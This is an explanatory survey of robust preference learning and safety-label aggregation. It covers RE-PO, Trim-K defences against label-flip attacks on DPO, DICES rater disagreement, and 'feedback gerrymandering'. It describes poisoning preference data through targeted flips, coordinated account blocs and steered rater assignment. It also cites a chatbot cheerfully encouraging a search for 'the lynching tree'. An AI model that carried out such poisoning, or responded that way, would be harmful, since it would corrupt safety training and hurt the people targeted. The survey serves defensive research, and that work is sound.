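Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. A response's score is then a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model and its probability under a fixed reference model. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds the flip model to DPO and several similar methods.

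Let *p* be the probability the language model gives to the reported preference, and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The E-step computes the probability that the report is correct:

*w* = *p*η / [*p*η + (1 − *p*)(1 − η)].

The M-step trains the model on the reported preference with weight *w* and on the opposite one with weight 1 − *w*. It also sets η to the average *w* over the annotator's reports. If η is 0.9 and the model gives a reported preference a 2% chance, *w* is about 16%, so the M-step trains the model mostly on the opposite preference. This is right if the annotator misclicked, but not if the annotator was correcting the model's mistake.

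Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a language model whose preference probabilities are already correct, which is what training is supposed to achieve. RE-PO therefore relies on the model's initial preference probabilities, whereas TriTrust-PBRL relies on the majority. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model is badly misaligned, RE-PO could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

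The main tests used AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of general response quality. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%. Much of that gain depended on starting η at 0.9, since three other starting values gave gains of between 2.4 and 2.9 points. The training data didn't identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated them all as one person.

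MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, provided a better test of annotator reliability. On this dataset, RE-PO raised the Mistral model's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 36.7% to 41.1%. It rated most annotators as highly reliable and a smaller group as much less reliable. In a separate check with artificial noise, its estimates closely followed the true reliability of two simulated annotators.

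When several people judge the same pair, the operator can apply Dawid–Skene directly, with three labels (first better, second better or tie). *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this, then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. On MultiPref's helpfulness ratings, this raised the Llama model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The method dropped 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. The annotators with the lowest estimated reliability had mostly labelled very few pairs, so an operator shouldn't treat a low score as evidence of trolling.

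### Guarantees against chosen flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can reverse any *K* of *N* comparisons. Its defence doesn't use annotators' identities, so it also works on anonymous data. It assumes a log-linear model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Under this assumption, reversing a comparison shifts the training gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, by a fixed amount. The size of this shift, called the impact, is proportional to the distance between the two responses' features. It is the same whether or not the label has already been reversed, so the operator can compute it before training.

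Trim-K removes the *K* comparisons with the largest impact, whether or not they look suspicious. A softer version keeps them with reduced weight. If *S* is the sum of the *K* largest impacts and δ the largest impact among the remaining comparisons, the gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

(*K*δ + *S*)/*N* + *K*δ/(*N* − *K*).

The first term limits the harm from discarding honest comparisons, and the second limits the harm from flips that remain. The bound holds for any *K* flips, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, the bound also limits how far the final model can move.

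The bound doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without any defence, *K* flips can shift the gradient by at most *S*/*N*, which is smaller than the bound for Trim-K. So whether trimming helps depends on the attack, as the experiments confirm. Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts and measured how far the trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data. A smaller difference is better, and the penalty in the table keeps the model close to its starting point.

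| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The last row shows backward correction adapted to comparisons and given the true flip rate. It was the best method against random flips but by far the worst of these against targeted flips, where it did nearly four times as much damage as using no defence. An operator who knows the error rate but not how the attacker chooses the flips can make things worse by correcting for it. An existing method designed for shifts in the data reached 0.103 against targeted flips, better than any method in the table.

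The operator must also choose *K*. The guarantee no longer applies if *K* is lower than the true number of flips, but trimming discards honest data if *K* is too high. Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 when there was no attack and *K* was set to 30% of the data.

Yang and colleagues ran smaller tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Of all these experiments, these tests come closest to safety feedback, but they used a different distance measure, so the numbers can't be compared with those in the table. When targeted flips made up 30% of the data, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.120 to 0.072, and adding Trim-K lowered it only to 0.071. When they made up 5%, the penalty raised the distance from 0.015 to 0.039, with or without Trim-K.

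The guarantees don't extend to full language models, because the effect of a flip changes as the model learns. In a small nonlinear network with 30% targeted flips, adding Trim-K to the penalty still improved the result from 0.141 to 0.115 (lower is better), and recomputing the impacts during training improved it further to 0.106.

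## How can an adversary be told from an honest minority?

Every estimator described so far assumes that each text has one true label and treats every other label as an error. But people also disagree in good faith about what is unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds with cheerful encouragement. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. If the operator's model labels the conversation "unsafe", it counts all 35 "safe" ratings as mistakes, whether they came from trolls, careless workers or people who sincerely saw no harm.

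### Two meanings of a label distribution

The label distribution of a collection is the share of its texts that are unsafe. For a single text, researchers use the term in two ways. It can mean uncertainty about one true label, such as a 60% probability that the text breaks the operator's policy, or the spread of opinion in a population, such as 60% of people considering the text unsafe. Asking more raters should bring the probability close to 0 or 1, but the share of people who consider the text unsafe may stay at 60% however many the operator asks.

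Dawid–Skene estimates the probability of a single true label for each text. Suppose a third of texts are unsafe and every annotator is right 60% of the time, on safe and unsafe texts alike. Each extra vote for "unsafe" multiplies the odds that the text is unsafe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The table shows the model's estimate for a text on which annotators split 60/40.

| Annotators | Votes, unsafe to safe | Dawid–Skene probability of "unsafe" | Share who consider it unsafe |
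|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 53% | 60% |
| 50 | 30 to 20 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 99.94% | 60% |

This model predicts a 60/40 split for an unsafe text, so it treats all the dissent as chance. The 99.94% is correct if the model's assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how many people object to the text.

These outputs are often wrong even as probabilities that a single label is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* tests whether, for example, labels given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Across 39 datasets labelled by people, Dawid–Skene was overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 points between confidence and accuracy. Majority vote, using the winning label's share of the votes as its confidence, was underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 points.

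Temperature scaling, the standard fix, divides the log-odds by a number fitted on texts with trusted labels. Dividing by 4, for example, would turn 99.94% into 86%. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid–Skene's average gap to 5.9 points but majority vote's only to 10.6. Mixing some of Dawid–Skene's probabilities into the vote shares before scaling reduced majority vote's gap to 8.5. The study also proves that the best possible vote, which uses the annotators' true error rates, is perfectly calibrated if annotators' labels are independent given the true label. These comparisons use a single reference label per item, so even a perfectly calibrated probability of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of people would agree with the label.

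### How safety ratings differ between groups

The lynching conversation comes from DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) present in *DICES Dataset*. For the smaller part, DICES-350, the researchers had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Raters answered 16 safety questions, and one "yes" was enough to label a conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

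*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares how much the members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else. Both measures are 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the first divided by the second is above 1, that suggests the group shares a view that outsiders don't.

| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
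|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. Theirs is the only ratio in the table that stays statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Agreement is low even within the most cohesive groups, so an operator can't predict well how someone will rate a conversation from their race and gender.

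Combining demographic categories can reveal differences in safety ratings that single categories hide. Using data from 252 raters across both parts of DICES, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but they estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found a similar pattern in image ratings, with a ratio of only 1.03 for Generation Z raters overall but 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters. These findings are still tentative. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviewed earlier work on safety ratings and found only one study that used a robust method, such as multilevel regression, to measure the effect of culture on disagreement. None of the studies accounted for all the standard demographic attributes.

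### How reliability weighting can silence a group

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a crowd. Everyone considers the same 10% of texts unsafe and the same 80% harmless. The remaining 10% contain coded insults, which the minority considers unsafe and the majority considers harmless. Each annotator reports their own view correctly 95% of the time.

Dawid–Skene follows the majority and treats the coded insults as safe. It then counts the minority's reports of them as false alarms, which raises the minority's estimated false-alarm rate to 15%, compared with 5% for the majority. As a result, an "unsafe" vote from a minority member gets a weight of 1.8 instead of 2.9.

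Suppose five people label a new coded insult, and three of them belong to the minority. Those three label it unsafe and the other two label it safe, so a majority vote marks it unsafe. Dawid–Skene gives the text only a 7% chance of being unsafe, whereas equal weights would give 68%. The model has learned to discount the minority on the texts where they may know something that others don't. Fitting a transition matrix to the group would only estimate the 15% more precisely.

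A group that disagrees with the consensus on most texts fares even worse, because a model that allows negative weights treats its votes as evidence for the opposite answer. A group could disagree that often if the operator collects ratings mainly on contested texts. Hosseini and colleagues note that in their own method, an annotator's apparent quality depends on the ranking the model has learned so far.

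Filters have the same weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) restored the 19 rejected raters to DICES-350 and tested whether three common methods could find them. One method, MACE, estimates how often each person gives the true label instead of following a personal spamming pattern. The other two score people by their agreement with others. Two of the three methods did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed few people, and they did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2–4%. In a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them known spammers, no method ever did better than removing nobody.

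Once about 5% of people had been removed, removing more moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers had the same distribution of answers as everyone else, and those who stood out varied their answers unusually little. The filters were better at catching simulated spammers who clicked at random, but real spammers seldom did this.

The test may even overstate how well the filters work. Homan and colleagues report that the screening of DICES raters began by flagging people who disagreed with others unusually often, answered too uniformly or took an unusual amount of time. Reviewers then inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand. Some of the 19 "spammers" may therefore have been honest dissenters, and removing them would still count as a success.

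*Brexit Means Brexit* used a simple rule of this kind, flagging anyone who matched the majority of the other annotators on less than 25% of posts. After the researchers replaced the flagged workers' labels, agreement in two batches rose from 0.75 and 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.91. The manual inspection described earlier supports their suspicions, but the rise in agreement doesn't, because removing honest dissenters would also raise it. With three possible labels, someone who clicks at random matches the majority about a third of the time, so this rule would usually miss them but might flag a sincere person with unusual views.

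### One policy or many opinions?

The case for a single label based on a written policy is that a filter must either block a message or let it through, so the operator needs a rule that it can explain and apply to everyone. Crowd opinion can be a poor substitute. In DICES-350, the majority disagreed with trust and safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. A policy also lets the operator call a label wrong without deciding whether the annotator was lying.

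But someone has to interpret the policy, for example by deciding whether a borderline remark incites hatred. If the people who decide all have similar backgrounds, their shared view becomes the standard. For DICES-350, one expert gave each label and a pool of five others verified it. These experts also write the rating guidelines, so their agreement shows that they apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines correctly separate safe content from unsafe content.

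Modelling the disagreement keeps information that a single label discards. An operator who knows how each group rated the lynching conversation could block it because most Black raters found it unsafe, even if most people in a different crowd found it harmless. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that a single ground truth or a majority vote marginalises minority perspectives.

The best reply is that attackers can exploit any rule that protects small, cohesive groups. A bloc of fake accounts can pose as such a group and claim its demographics, which annotators report themselves. The estimates are also imprecise. With 23 Black raters, the 70% figure has a standard error of about 10 points, and an ordinary dataset with five raters per text can't provide such figures.

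This reply is much weaker if the operator recruits a panel of raters and checks who they are. The operator can use the panel to write and revise the policy, and then judge the open crowd's labels by it. Minority views would then influence the policy, but anonymous accounts would not have the same power over it.

### Bias against certain kinds of text

Fairness also concerns the people the texts mention. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* divides texts into two groups, such as comments that do or don't mention a discriminated group. The parity gap is the difference between the share of texts labelled toxic in one group and the share in the other. The paper examines how far the gap in the combined labels can differ from the gap in the true labels.

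For the best possible vote, the difference is at most twice the product, over all annotators, of

2√(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the annotator's accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on every text here. An annotator who is right 80% of the time contributes a factor of 0.8, and so does a troll who is right 20% of the time. With ten of each, the bound is 2 × 0.8²⁰, or 2.3 percentage points. Adversaries therefore do no harm if the operator knows their true accuracies. Majority vote has a similar guarantee only if competent annotators sufficiently outnumber the adversaries.

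When annotators in a small crowd share a bias, majority vote can magnify it. Suppose five annotators each label 55% of one kind of comment toxic and 45% of another kind, and their labels are independent within each kind. The gap between the two rates is 10 points for each annotator but 19 points for the majority vote, close to the study's upper bound of 21.

The study's algorithm, FairCrowd, limits the gap by using a different threshold for each kind of text. Dawid–Skene's probabilities can be so close to 0 and 1 that the researchers had to spread some of them out before adjusting the thresholds. The method works the same way whether prejudice or sabotage caused the gap. It would also reduce a real gap, such as one that exists because comments mentioning a group are toxic more often. The groups are groups of texts, not of annotators, so a small gap doesn't show that minority annotators influenced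 the labels.

### Steering a classifier with honest raters

Someone can manipulate a classifier without any false labels when honest people disagree in predictable ways. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a collector who decides which person rates which text. Suppose Alice tends to find health advice unsafe, and Bob tends to find political replies unsafe. Giving Alice the health text and Bob the political one makes two "unsafe" labels more likely than the opposite assignment would, even though both people answer truthfully and do the same amount of work.

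The experiments used recorded DICES ratings. The collector saw each person's ratings of 100 past conversations and predicted how that person would rate new ones. It then assigned raters to conversations to maximize the predicted number of "unsafe" ratings, without changing anyone's workload, the number of raters per conversation or the demographic mix of each panel. A language model trained on the honest ratings from this assignment then judged other conversations. The table compares it with the average of models trained on six assignments that ignored past ratings.

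| Design | Training conversations | Change in share flagged unsafe, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, first split | 104 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES-350, second split | 104 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| DICES-990, smaller set | 144 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES-990, larger set | 432 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point shift shows how large the effect can be, but it isn't typical, since another split of the same conversations gave only 5 points. The result for the larger set is uncertain because its interval includes zero and an earlier comparison with two other neutral assignments gave a change of −5.5 points. In that design, models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions on average, so even an innocent choice of who rates what can affect many texts. Each estimate also comes from only two or three training runs.

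Checking individual raters would not find this attack, because none of them lies, so the operator has to audit which content each rater is assigned. In a test on ratings of road hazards in videos, Liu and colleagues fixed half the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings. This reduced the difference between models steered towards high and low ratings from 7.0 to 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. Quotas for the kinds of content each person rates also helped with videos but showed no clear benefit on DICES.

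### What could reveal malice

Aroyo et al. and Prabhakaran et al. both say that separating valuable disagreement from error needs more work. Disagreement with the majority isn't enough to tell the two apart, so an operator needs other evidence.

An operator can test consistency by showing people the same texts again some weeks later. If there are two labels to choose from, someone who clicks at random has about a 1% chance of repeating at least nine of ten answers, while someone with settled views will usually do so. Inconsistent answers are therefore good evidence of carelessness, but the test is poor at detecting insincerity, because a troll who always lies about one topic will pass it, as will a spammer who always clicks "safe". A sudden change in how a long-standing annotator labels is worth investigating, though it can also result from new instructions or from an event that changed what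 a phrase means.

Annotators' accuracy on uncontroversial texts helps distinguish dissenters from careless workers. In the example with coded insults, minority members match the consensus on 86% of all texts, as does a careless worker who errs on 14% of texts of every kind. On the texts that everyone agrees about, the minority members are right 95% of the time and the careless worker 86%. Hidden test questions can measure this difference if the operator chooses texts on which every group agrees, since a large overall majority can hide a small group's objection. Failing these questions suggests carelessness or hostility, but an attacker who lies only about contested texts will pass.

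Annotators' stated reasons can reveal mistakes that the labels alone would not show. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how sentences relate to each other, annotators explained each label and later judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. In one example, another annotator accepted an explanation that its author later rejected, and the study counted that label as an error. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items, or five minutes per item. DICES has a quicker version, since each "yes" to a specific question shows what kind of harm the rater saw.

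Annotators' reasons are much less useful against deliberate liars, because an explanation may show that a position is reasonable but not that the annotator believes it. *EVADE* (2025) cites work in which language models, given people's labels, wrote explanations that served about as well as human ones for estimating how human judgments vary. A troll can therefore use a language model to get a plausible defence of almost any label.

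Coordination between accounts is stronger evidence, provided the operator doesn't mistake a shared opinion for it. The earlier test for shared errors, which exposed the colluding bloc, would also flag the honest minority. On that test, two minority members have an excess agreement of 0.29, compared with 0.08 for two bloc members, because about two thirds of the minority members' supposed errors fall on the coded insults. Shared accidental slips are better evidence of coordination. Two people who share a view but work independently slip on different texts, and in this example they agree on about 90% of texts. Accounts that copy one another also share their slips, although a careful attacker can add random differences.

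Account records can add evidence of coordination that doesn't depend on annotators' opinions, such as many accounts created together or submitting the same labels within seconds. But sincere people may also coordinate. Coordinated labels aren't independent, which justifies counting them as fewer votes even if the operator can't tell whether the annotators believe what they reported.
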